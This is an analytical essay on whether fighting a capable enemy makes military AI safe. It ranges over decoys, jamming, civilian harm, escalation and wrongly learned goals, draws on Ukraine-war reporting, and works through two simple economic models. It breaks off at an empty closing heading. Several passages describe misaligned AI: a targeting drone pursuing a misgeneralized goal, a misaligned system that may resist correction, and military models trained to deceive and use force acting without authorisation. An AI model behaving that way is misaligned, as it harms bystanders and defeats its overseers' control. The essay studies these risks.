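# Safety failures in military AI that enemies do not exploit: civilian harm, escalation and wrongly learned goals

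## Which failures an enemy can find and use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, steer weapons and advise commanders. Many of these systems learned their task from examples, so engineers cannot tell from the code how one will behave in a new situation. In war, an opponent looks for the resulting mistakes and uses them, but it has no reason to exploit every one. Those it ignores may include mistakes that kill civilians or spread a war. Some people expect war to make military AI safe because an army with a faulty system loses battles until it repairs the fault, but this pressure may not apply to faults the enemy ignores.

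Consider a small drone that flies along a road behind enemy lines, recognises military vehicles through its camera and dives into one. Real weapons come close to this. Ukraine sends the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone with a reported price of $6,000, against Russian supply trucks on roads that civilians also drive, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, a report from the broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The operator picks an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone does the rest. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told the broadcaster that a human authorises every strike. The drone in the example goes one step further and chooses for itself. It can fail in at least six ways:

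- A decoy fools it, and it dives into a plywood truck.
- Jamming blinds it, and it loses its way or its radio link.
- It hits a vehicle of its own side.
- It hits a civilian car.
- It follows a target across a border, fires into a country that was not fighting, and widens the war.
- It has learned to seek "vehicles near roads" instead of enemy vehicles.

Adversarial pressure is the push to fix a system's failures that comes from an opponent who looks for them and uses them. Decoys and jammers are the clearest source. They push developers toward robustness, which means performing as intended under deception, interference or unfamiliar conditions. The civilian car is a case of third-party harm, which is harm to people who are neither the system's operators nor their enemy, chiefly civilians. The shot across the border is a case of unintended escalation, in which a conflict grows in violence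 or scope beyond what the leaders on either side wanted.

The drone that seeks roadside vehicles is misaligned, meaning that it pursues an objective other than the one its developers or operators intend. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that misalignment can emerge from training with no adversary involved. The drone's misalignment is a case of goal misgeneralization. Its developers trained it with a correct reward, but it learned a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

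*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains how a system can learn the wrong goal. Training scores candidate functions on a set of examples and keeps one that scores well. Two functions can score equally well on those examples but disagree about other cases. The score then gives no reason to prefer either, so the result depends on the learning method's biases and on chance, such as the random values from which training starts. Suppose every enemy truck in a drone's training pictures stood near a road, and the pictures showed no other roadside vehicles. "Enemy vehicle" and "vehicle near a road" would then earn the same score.

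Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It trained beside an expert bot and learned to follow it. When the researchers put in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering skilfully round obstacles while it kept losing points. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. They count the first failure as goal misgeneralization and the second as only a loss of competence. The misled agent did worse than the stuck one because it lost points by following the wrong bot, when it would have lost roughly none by standing still.

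They also class goal misgeneralization as a special kind of robustness failure, so an army that improved robustness in general would also be working on wrongly learned goals. Much of the disagreement is about whether an army under fire would do that or work only on the tricks its enemy is currently using.

### Four conditions for a correction

An enemy leads an army to correct a failure in a system if, and only if, the enemy can find the failure, can trigger it and gains from doing so, and the army notices the loss and traces it to the system.

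Image recognition in Ukrainian drones seems to have a weakness that an enemy can find and use. In 2026, Russian forces painted zebra patterns on military vehicles, apparently to confuse it. They could guess at the weakness without seeing inside the software because, as RFE/RL points out, forest green paint and the "Z" symbol of the Russian invasion would be obvious cues for such a system to learn. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster that stripes would certainly affect the detector's performance if its database held no such patterns. Machine vision often relies on a few specific features, a fault that engineers call brittleness. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas, explains the stripes as an attempt to hide the expected features behind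 unexpected ones. Paint is cheap, and Russia clearly gains if a truck survives. The Brave1 spokesman said that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage.

It is less clear how well the stripes work, because the engineers were predicting an effect and had no hit rates from the field. Todd Humphreys, who works at the Texas laboratory, told RFE/RL that the classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which Russia could change the pattern and the cycle would start again. Later photographs already show a truck in black and white swirls. The enemy therefore forces a correction, but it may be a narrow one that covers only striped vehicles.

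Jamming led to a bigger change. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Ukraine pursued drones that lock on to a target by machine vision because Russian electronic warfare was cutting drones off from their operators. Every condition clearly holds here, since a drone that never arrives is hard to overlook. But the fix gives the drone more control over its final approach. In the extreme case, the drone has no radio link at all, so no one can jam it through that link and no operator can call it off when a family car comes into view.

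Decoys work on the same principle as paint. Russia has reportedly put mannequins in trenches to fool Ukrainian drones (Miller, 2026, *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*). Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, expects that a new fake may work the first time a system sees it, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise it afterwards. He presents the effect on automated classifiers as a hypothesis. Maurin served at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys.

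His account of the air war suggests that decoys don't necessarily lead to more discerning machines. Russia mixes unarmed drones costing less than $10,000 into its attacks, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Ukraine responded in part with $2,500 interceptors. This was a sensible response to decoys because it made wasted shots cheap, but it did not improve recognition. A wasted shot in the sky may hurt nobody, but on a road it hits whatever the drone mistook for a truck.

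The table applies the four conditions to the example drone. The entries are judgments, and "doubtful" means that the answer turns on circumstances.

| Failure | Can the enemy find it? | Can the enemy bring it about? | Does the enemy gain? | Does the army notice and trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decoy fools it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if footage comes back |
| Jamming blinds it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
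| It hits its own side | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| It hits a civilian car | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| It fires across a border | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, but late |
| It seeks "vehicles near roads" | Doubtful | Yes, once found | Doubtful | Doubtful |

### The doubtful cells

An enemy that holds the road will see the burnt civilian car. It could provoke more such strikes by running its trucks in civilian traffic or disguising them as delivery vans. Each strike on a car helps the enemy, because the drone has missed a truck and pictures of the dead are useful propaganda. But if the dead are its own citizens, it also has a reason to prevent the strikes. The attacking army may never learn what it hit, because the wreck is in enemy territory and the drone's camera was destroyed in the strike.

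A Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 illustrates that finding a failure does little for an enemy by itself. The drone was meant to pick out propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to get round a nearby building, exploded and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian experts then got further into the system than most enemies could expect to. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, says the onboard minicomputer was unencrypted and the experts examined its stored terrain images and code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to attack. Ukraine can use that knowledge to make later drones miss, which Russia would then have to respond to, but it cannot use the three deaths to make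 Russia lose anything on the battlefield. The drone also sent nothing back, since it had no antenna for contact with an operator and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting.

The case is imperfect because the operators had aimed at a petrol station in a city, and Russia may not regard civilian deaths there as a failure. Russia does have a reason to stop its drones from colliding with buildings, as this one did, but with that fix the next drone would reach the propane tanks.

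Even outsiders who investigate find it hard to trace a death to the software. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that when a Hornet attacks, it is very difficult to know what part AI played in the decision to strike. The maker would not discuss the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not answer questions. The monitoring group Airwars identified a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the one civilian whose death the US military admitted after strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes the strikes as AI-assisted and says that no military had acknowledged civilian harm from such strikes before. Armies may know more than they admit, so their public silence does not prove that the fourth condition fails.

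*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI weapon on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire across the border. An enemy could learn to provoke this response, but in most wars it would not want to, because it would also have to fight the larger war that could follow. The exception is a side that hopes to draw another country in. The army using the weapon would notice the failure only after the harm was done, when a foreign government protested or shot back.

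The wrongly learned goal is the hardest failure to classify. An enemy that discovered the goal could exploit it like any other weakness, by parking scrap cars beside the road for the drone to attack and sending its trucks across the fields. But to discover it, the enemy would have to study wreckage or watch many attacks for a pattern. Meanwhile, the army sees its drone destroying trucks beside roads, which looks like success. CNAS warns that if a targeting system has learned to target the wrong things, making it more capable may only make it better at finding them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same argument about AI planning in general.

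### Who bears the loss

Friendly fire fails, or barely meets, two of the conditions for an enemy to exploit a failure, yet armies work hard to prevent it without an enemy exposing the problem. In 2003 American Patriot air defence systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. CNAS counts incidents like these among the causes of decades of investment in testing. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and track people. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that the guns have no automatic firing option because of concerns over friendly fire, though the company says it could enable one after more experience and feedback from ground forces.

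When a failure kills the operator's own soldiers, the operator's army suffers the loss. A drone that hits a civilian car by mistake kills someone outside the army, which loses only the drone, worth about $6,000, and perhaps the chance to hit an enemy truck. Escalation falls between these cases because a wider war harms the army that started it as well as everyone else.

There are three positions on whether fighting a capable enemy makes military AI safe for everyone it can hurt or only hard to beat. The first is that a capable enemy forces armies to build AI that is safe in every respect, because a machine good enough to see through deception will also be good enough to leave a civilian car alone. The second is that armies under enemy pressure fix the failures the enemy exploits and leave the others as they were, or make them worse if the work draws effort away from them. The third is that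 enemy pressure doesn't make armies fix those other failures, but law, allies and commanders' own interests do.

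## The view that an able enemy forces military AI to become safe

Armies want their weapons to work because soldiers' lives depend on them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this case. He oversaw the US Defense Department office that rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once switched on. "Weapons that are not reliable or aren't safe by definition don't work well", he told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He added that commanders and operators, whose lives may depend on these weapons, are "strongly incentivized to get it right".

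The full argument has four steps:

1. Unreliable systems lose battles, so armies repair them or drop them.
2. Commanders refuse tools they cannot predict or stop.
3. The skill that separates a hidden tank from a decoy also separates a soldier from a civilian.
4. A capable enemy looks for every weakness, including those that critics expect it to ignore.

Its defenders mostly argue for one or two of these steps, and some of them have doubts about the rest.

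### Reliability in battle

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) applies the argument to nuclear early warning, where critics fear that an algorithm could mistake something harmless for a missile launch. He replies that modern militaries test their systems strictly, and that the difficulty of validating AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. He also considers the objection that armed forces around the world run computer networks with well-known security holes. He answers that such a network works well unless someone hacks it, whereas an algorithm can fail through poor training data alone.

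If he is right, failures that can occur without an enemy may be easier to catch, because they can appear in peacetime tests. Tests might show that the drone had learned to seek roadside vehicles, but only if the testers thought to put a harmless vehicle beside the road.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he agrees that militaries have "strong bureaucratic and institutional imperatives" to field robust and secure systems. They often make equipment tougher than its commercial equivalent, even if it becomes bulkier or harder to use. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield".

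Scharre does not conclude that armies will end up with safe AI. Militaries tolerate a lot of accidents, which caused nearly 32% of US service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020. They also cut corners when they are in a hurry. The programme for the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, was under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The military was risking its own people, so it had the incentive Horowitz describes, but it still cut testing to save time. Scharre thinks militaries could be most tempted to take shortcuts in wartime, which is also when pressure from an enemy is greatest.

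Kyle Bogosian, who has served in a field artillery unit, makes the strongest version of this argument in a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that machines built to kill will face the strictest demands for safe, reliable and ethical behaviour, and he expects military testing to produce standards that civilian AI could adopt. His main evidence is that military equipment is generally hardened and difficult to get into, which supports the claim about reliability better than the claim about ethics.

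### What commanders will trust

A commander might reject a perfectly reliable weapon because it takes decisions away from people. Horowitz argues that militaries like to have full control over their weapons, especially those capable of mass destruction, and that leaders want to stay free to choose what to do when a conflict might escalate. His example is the B-21, an American bomber that can carry nuclear weapons. The United States decided against flying it without a crew in its nuclear role, and the general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he very much liked having a "man in the loop". Commanders who feel this way would also turn down a drone that might fire across a border, even if no enemy had ever tricked one into doing so.

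Soldiers can distrust machines more than is warranted, and armies that refuse good weapons will presumably refuse erratic ones too. Horowitz cites survey research in which troops calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals kept using muzzle-loading guns although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature.

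The Patriot air defence system is the best example of commanders taking back control. *The Devil You Know*, by two US Navy officers (Clark and McLemore, 2019), recounts how Patriot batteries shot down the two allied aircraft in 2003 while in a mode that let them fire without human action. After the last of the deaths, commanders switched the batteries to a mode in which an operator had to give the order to fire, and the friendly-fire incidents ended.

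Clark and McLemore add that this change might not have been possible if the Iraqi military had posed a greater threat. This is a problem for the argument, because it suggests that the safer setting was possible only because the enemy was weak. They distinguish "restrained" AI, which people deliberately slow down so that they can follow its actions, from "unrestrained" AI, which may act too fast for anyone to understand. Using restrained AI could be dangerous against an opponent who uses unrestrained AI. A commander who distrusts a fast system may therefore switch it on anyway to avoid losing.

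Commanders may also trust a system too much. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully accurate information. Researchers call this automation bias. Horowitz expects it to be strongest while a technology is new and its reputation exceeds its performance. He expects people then to distrust the technology too much before their expectations eventually become realistic. He worries most about senior leaders, who may lack the training and procedures that soldiers in the field have. Commanders are therefore likely to be least cautious early on, when a system probably has the most undiscovered faults.

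### From decoys to civilians

The argument so far barely covers people outside the army. Bogosian later tried to extend it to them in *On AI weapons*, written under his forum name, kbog (2019). He reasons that no military will adopt a weapon that cannot tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones, and that a machine that can do this as well as a human could also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. Civilians would then benefit from a skill that the army needed for its own protection.

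This is plausible for the example drone. To avoid plywood trucks, it has to learn the details that distinguish real military trucks, and a family car lacks those details too. The argument is weaker when fighters and civilians look alike. Scharre gave 80,000 Hours the example of a person in a dark alley holding a long object. AI could probably become better than humans at telling a rifle from a rake. Judging whether the person is a combatant is much harder, because civilians in the area may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and someone with a shovel may have just buried a bomb.

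Proponents also point to the history of precision weapons. Scharre says that in the Second World War, air forces had to drop massive amounts of explosive on a city to hit one bridge or factory. Bombs guided by laser or GPS can hit the target itself. Fewer civilians die as a result, and Americans debating drone strikes came to expect no civilian deaths. Scharre thinks AI could continue this trend, and calls the argument "super strong" if militaries are trying to spare civilians. Horowitz told Schneider that today's more accurate weapons generally make civilian casualties less likely.

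This history is good evidence that military performance and civilian protection can improve together. A bomb that misses is wasted, so air forces had their own reasons to pay for accuracy. But accuracy only determines whether a weapon hits what it was aimed at. Horowitz notes that some missiles home in on enemy radar with no human supervision after launch, and that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. A more accurate missile would hit that radar more often. How civilians have fared under AI targeting has to be judged separately, from the record of its use.

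The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, describes systems that do more than improve accuracy. They look for civilians passing through an area, recognise the symbols that mark humanitarian sites and can pause an attack when they detect a risk. Such systems would clearly help, but their designers built them specifically to reduce harm to bystanders. They show what an army can do if it wants to protect civilians, which is not evidence that fighting a capable enemy will make it want to.

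### An enemy that looks everywhere

Critics reply that an enemy will leave some faults alone. The best answer is that neither side knows in advance which faults will be useful. The enemy will try whatever it can think of, and the army cannot predict what the enemy will find, so it should repair a wide range of faults. Even a fault that seems useless may help the enemy, which could provoke strikes on civilians for propaganda or use scrap cars to lure the drone that seeks roadside vehicles.

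Some of the critics' own claims support this view. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI-powered weapons bring unanticipated escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and weaker human oversight, all of which they say threaten military effectiveness. If so, an army that cares only about winning has a reason to work on all three problems.

Even so, this seems to be the weakest of the four steps. An army with limited time will repair the faults that are making it lose battles this month before those an enemy might discover next year. Some dangers may not come from faults at all. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for CNAS (2021), accept that AI systems could be robust, secure and working properly but still create problems for international stability, for example by speeding up combat. Bogosian hopes that a machine capable of reasoning about military rules would be as sceptical of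 strange orders as a human soldier. Advanced systems may turn out that way, but a cheap drone that compares camera images with a list of targets does not reason about its orders.

### A model of the trade-off

This view depends on safety and performance improving together. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to examine what competitors do when the two go together and when they conflict. The competitors in the model are developers racing to build a powerful new AI system, and it does not include battles or enemy attacks.

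Each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. A developer with more performance than its rivals is more likely to win a prize. Safety reduces the chance of a disaster, in which nobody gets the prize and every developer pays a cost. Two equations describe what the computing power buys:

- Performance: *p* = *B* · *X*ₚᵝ
- Safety: *s* = *A* · *X*ₛᵅ · *p*⁻ᶿ

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power devoted to performance and to safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive that computing power is, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more of it. The quantity *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance.

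The important number is θ, which sets the "safety elasticity of performance". It is roughly the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and safety spending stays the same. Suppose a developer with nine-to-one odds of avoiding disaster doubles its performance. If θ is 0, the odds do not change. If θ is 1, they halve, and the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 90% to about 82%. With α at 0.5, the developer would then have to quadruple its safety computing to get back to 90%. If θ is −1, better performance makes the system safer, and the chance rises to about 95%.

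When θ is small or negative, a developer can compete hard without giving up safety, and it wants to stay safe because it would lose the prize in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues find that developers then keep safety high even when closely matched. When θ is large, every gain in performance makes a given level of safety more expensive. Closely matched developers then cut corners on safety, because one that holds back to stay safe is more likely to lose the race, while its rivals share the benefit of avoiding a disaster.

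Multiplying both kinds of computing by *c* multiplies a developer's safety by *c* to the power α − θβ, so more computing improves safety only if θ is less than α/β. For identical developers, cheaper computing therefore makes a disaster less likely when θ is below that threshold and more likely when it is above.

Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low for self-driving cars, because customers are unlikely to buy a car unless it is both capable and safe. But they note that letting a car drive itself on city streets as well as highways raises its performance and makes the same level of safety more costly. Military drones probably involve both kinds of change. Better recognition of trucks is likely to make a drone safer, while letting it hunt without a radio link on a road full of civilian traffic makes it more useful and more dangerous.

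One result of the model counts against the view that an able enemy makes military AI safe. A developer becomes almost perfectly safe if its computing is so cheap that its rivals cannot keep up, because it can then stop worrying about performance. Developers can also be safe when they face a strong rival and θ is low, but the rival does not make them safe.

These results are theoretical. The model assumes that computing power is the only input, that developers choose once and at the same time, that they know each other's abilities, and that none can drop out. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them. They also do not estimate θ for any weapon. Perhaps most importantly, safety in the model is a single quantity, and a disaster hurts every competitor. An unwanted war fits that description fairly well, but a civilian's death may not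 harm the competing armies at all.

### What has to be true

An army can have two kinds of reason to improve a safety property. Direct reward is what a developer or army gains from improving that property, whoever supplies the gain. Spillover is the effect, good or bad, that work on one property has on another. The view that an able enemy forces military AI to become safe holds in full only if every safety property has enough direct reward or helpful spillover.

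Armies benefit greatly and directly from preventing friendly fire. Protecting civilians depends mostly on the side benefits of getting better at telling trucks from decoys, and those benefits have to outweigh the harm from other changes, such as cutting the radio link to escape jamming. Wrongly learned goals will disappear only if armies improve their systems' general understanding of targets, since patching the systems against each trick as it appears would leave the goals in place. Avoiding escalation requires commanders to insist on control even when keeping control puts them at a disadvantage against a fast opponent. In every case the enemy must also leave the army enough time to test its systems.

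A better recognition system can reduce both the enemy trucks a drone misses and the civilian cars it hits, but someone still has to decide how certain the drone must be before it attacks. If it holds back when in doubt, some enemy trucks will get through. Attacking when in doubt loses the army a $6,000 drone for each mistake, and that price will look more acceptable the harder the enemy presses.

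## The view that enemy pressure leaves some failures untouched

People who hold the second position accept that a capable enemy makes armies work hard on some failures, but deny that this effort extends to the rest.

### Who pays for the mistakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology that will spread gradually, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and failures are expensive. They make an exception for the military. Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, tries to explain this exception in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), which gives his personal opinion.

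Medicine adopts AI slowly, because doctors can be liable for harm if they act on AI advice that is not yet part of standard practice. For an army, though, even a small gain in speed or precision may be worth having, and commanders have to assume the worst about what the enemy is building, so waiting looks like the more dangerous choice. Under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, officials are to treat the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than the risks of moving too slowly.

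The first view holds that facing an enemy makes an army careful, while Sullivan thinks it makes an army hurry. Both could be right about different properties of a system. An army might rush a drone to the front and still take great care that jamming doesn't stop it.

Sullivan's second point is that other people bear the consequences of many mistakes. Taxpayers pay for failed projects. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies for competing products, so that no single failure would hurt it much. On the battlefield, civilians bear the consequences. Sullivan says that AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. He argues that civilian deaths could rise steeply even if every target was lawful, because the law weighs the expected harm of each strike separately. This can happen without any malfunction, so there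 is no fault for the enemy to exploit or for engineers to repair.

His other example is "Test in Ukraine", a programme in which Brave1 lets foreign companies try out weapons at the front. The companies get performance data from real combat and avoid waiting months for test permits. Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences when something goes wrong. The soldiers are probably better placed than the civilians, since much of what the companies want is feedback from the people using the weapons.

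Secrecy makes the problem worse. Judges can catch legal citations that a chatbot invented, and job applicants can sue over a hiring program that discriminates. Classification keeps outsiders from checking military systems in the same way, and governments can invoke state secrets in court. The army itself may not know what happened. Sullivan cites military research that attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias as a recurring problem. Those years predate today's targeting software, but an analyst who expects to see a dead fighter can make the same mistake when reviewing an AI system's work. Armies also tend to reward reports of success. They are therefore least likely to notice and trace a failure when they had no pressing reason to count the victims.

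This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how often the systems go wrong. Sullivan acknowledges that the real performance of the Israeli tools is unknown.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that technologists use talk of an arms race with China to justify accepting more risk from military AI than older safety rules would allow. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They note that Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the American atomic bomb, developed the first formal methods of risk analysis for nuclear technology during the arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power he recommended a risk threshold (the level of risk above which someone has to act) of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

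So the United States had a very capable enemy and strict safety limits at the same time. But elected representatives, regulators and experts set those limits, and the Soviet Union had no part in it. The example is about power stations more than weapons, though Khlaaf and Myers West say the same tradition shaped standards for defence systems.

They do not fully share the second view. They expect lower thresholds to harm soldiers as well as civilians, and they warn that building commercial AI models into military systems gives attackers new ways in. If they are right, an enemy would exploit at least some of the carelessness they describe.

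### Failures that need no attacker

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, made a related argument in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), before the current generation of AI existed. Armed forces seek better technology than their rivals partly to deter attack, but, he wrote, "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Danzig thinks that such complex and opaque technologies are bound to produce accidents, and that the armed forces will sometimes lose control of what they build. Getting ahead makes this worse because rivals copy each new weapon, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety, and the number of systems that can interact in unexpected ways grows. He says nobody can reliably estimate the resulting risk.

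Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), an article based partly on his work, gives some imagined cases. An AI system might keep mistaking construction workers with pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. Another might wrongly trace a North Korean cyberattack on the American power grid to Russia. A person would still decide whether to shoot or retaliate, but would rely on information from the system that had made the mistake.

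Danzig also points out that a company can test a self-driving car on public roads, while an army can't fully rehearse what its enemy will do. This complicates the idea that enemies make AI safer. An enemy's new tactics put the system in new situations, and some of the resulting errors will hurt bystanders without helping the enemy.

Accidents can also start wars. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents, examines the 2017 collision between the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer, and a tanker. Navies still rely on navigation software like the destroyer's. *Machine Failing* warns that an accident at sea could be one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China.

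But a collision also kills the navy's own sailors, so the navy has a strong reason to prevent the next one, as armies do with friendly fire. Danzig wants the American military to shift some of the immense energy it puts into preparing for hostile acts to planning for accidents.

CNAS's *Off Target* distinguishes adversarial compromise, in which an enemy has tampered with an AI system, from misalignment, which can arise without an enemy. A compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools detect both. An army looking for sabotage might therefore find a wrongly learned goal by chance, which lends some support to the first view.

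A wrongly learned goal can go unnoticed in training, and its errors are more likely to add up than those of a program that is merely unreliable. An unreliable logistics program wastes some resources and may correct itself, whereas a misaligned one keeps working towards the same wrong result and may resist correction.

A more capable system may also be more dangerous because people let it do more. At present, organisations usually do not let planning software carry out its plans, and they keep cyber tools in closed test environments. As systems improve, lifting these restrictions becomes more valuable, so the pressure to lift them grows. A capable enemy would presumably add to that pressure.

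Military work may make alignment harder. Developers have mostly tried to make their models helpful, honest and harmless, but an army needs a model that can keep secrets, deceive the enemy and help to use force, and that never does these things without authority. CNAS worries that such behaviour could spread into situations where nobody authorised it. The worry is reasonable, but there has been little research on whether military settings make models more prone to misalignment.

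### A model of divided effort

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who can measure only part of what a worker does. Teachers paid according to test scores may drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A factory worker paid per piece may make more pieces of lower quality, or wear out the machine.

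Paying teachers for test scores is more attractive if teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach creative thinking. If the two compete for the teacher's time, the payment draws effort away from whatever the test doesn't measure.

In a war, the enemy sets the test. Suppose an army divides its effort between two things. The amount *a* goes into resisting the enemy. The amount *s* goes into a property that only others feel, such as whether a drone spares civilian cars. The army chooses both to make this as large as possible:

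*B*·*a* + *r*·*s* − (*a*² + *s*²)/2 − *k*·*a*·*s*

*B* is adversarial pressure, or how much the army gains from each unit of effort spent resisting the enemy. *r* is the direct reward for the other property. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. *k* is the spillover: work on one task makes the other harder when *k* is positive and easier when it is negative. The army has a best choice only if *k* lies between −1 and 1.

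At that best choice, one more unit of either kind of effort brings in exactly what it costs:

- For resisting the enemy: *B* = *a* + *k*·*s*
- For the other property: *r* = *s* + *k*·*a*

The first equation gives *a* = *B* − *k*·*s*. Putting this into the second gives *r* = *s* + *k*·*B* − *k*²·*s*, and therefore:

*s* = (*r* − *k*·*B*) / (1 − *k*²)

Effort can't be negative, so *s* is zero whenever the formula gives a negative value. The table shows how *s* changes when the enemy becomes twice as dangerous and *B* rises from 1 to 2.

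| Spillover | *s* with a direct reward (*r* = 1) | *s* with no direct reward (*r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (*k* = 0.5) | Falls from 0.67 to 0 | Stays at 0 |
| None (*k* = 0) | Stays at 1 | Stays at 0 |
| Helpful (*k* = −0.5) | Rises from 2 to 2.67 | Rises from 0.67 to 1.33 |

The middle row shows the simplest form of the second position. Without spillover, the army does as much for civilians as the direct reward justifies, however hard the enemy presses. If there is no direct reward either, it does nothing for them. The top row shows a harsher version, in which the army does less for civilians as the enemy gets stronger, until it does nothing.

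The bottom row supports the first position. An army that gains nothing from sparing civilians still works on it, because that work makes the drone easier to harden against the enemy. Someone who believes seeing through decoys and recognising family cars are nearly the same skill thinks *k* is well below zero.

The two numbers have separate jobs. Direct reward affects how much the army does, but only the spillover determines whether a stronger enemy raises or lowers that amount. For each unit that *B* rises, *s* changes by −*k*/(1 − *k*²), and *r* does not appear in that expression. (Once *s* has reached zero, it stays there.)

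The three positions can be stated in terms of *r* and *k*. The first is that *k* is clearly negative for every safety property. The second is that for some properties *r* is small and *k* is close to zero or positive. The third is that *k* matters less because law, allies and commanders' own interests make *r* large. A person can consistently hold different positions on different properties, for example by thinking that decoy recognition helps civilians a great deal but does nothing about escalation.

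The model also suggests a difficulty for the third position. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and a government wants its army to keep *s* at 1. The direct reward then has to be 1.25 when *B* is 1 and 1.75 when *B* is 2. Rules that work well enough in a limited war could therefore fail in a desperate one, unless someone enforces them more strictly just when the army is least willing to obey.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies apply only in part. Their employer can weaken the reward for the measured task, for example by paying teachers a fixed wage, but an army doesn't control how hard its enemy attacks. It could restrict what its units may do, reward the neglected task directly, or give the two tasks to different people. A separate office that tested weapons for civilian harm, with its own staff and budget, wouldn't compete for the engineers who work on jamming. This would move *k* from 0.5 towards zero.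 Someone would still have to want the office to succeed, because it would do nothing if *k* and *r* were both zero.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured *r* or *k* for a real weapon, so the model makes the disagreement precise but can't settle it. The values of 0.5 and −0.5 are illustrations, and the costs are squared to keep the algebra short.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that *s* measures effort, not harm. Better recognition of trucks might spare some civilian cars even if the army spent no time on protecting them, and the model would not count that benefit. The model also leaves out how often the army uses the weapon. If a drone makes half as many mistakes per flight but the army flies it ten times as often, it hits five times as many civilian cars. Sullivan's Gaza example is similar, because he is concerned with the number of strikes rather than the error rate.

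The model also assumes that the enemy applies a fixed amount of pressure, whereas a real enemy changes its methods when the old ones stop working. It treats *k* as one number, but *k* differs between fixes such as better recognition and cutting the radio link. An army under attack will choose between such fixes mainly by how well they work against the enemy, so it may end up with a worse *k* than another fix would have given.

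Finally, *r* covers many motives. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without any incentive because they like it or care about it, as many teachers do. Soldiers may likewise try to spare civilians because they think killing them is wrong. In the model, this motive is part of the direct reward, along with fear of prosecution and pressure from allies.

### When both sides share the danger

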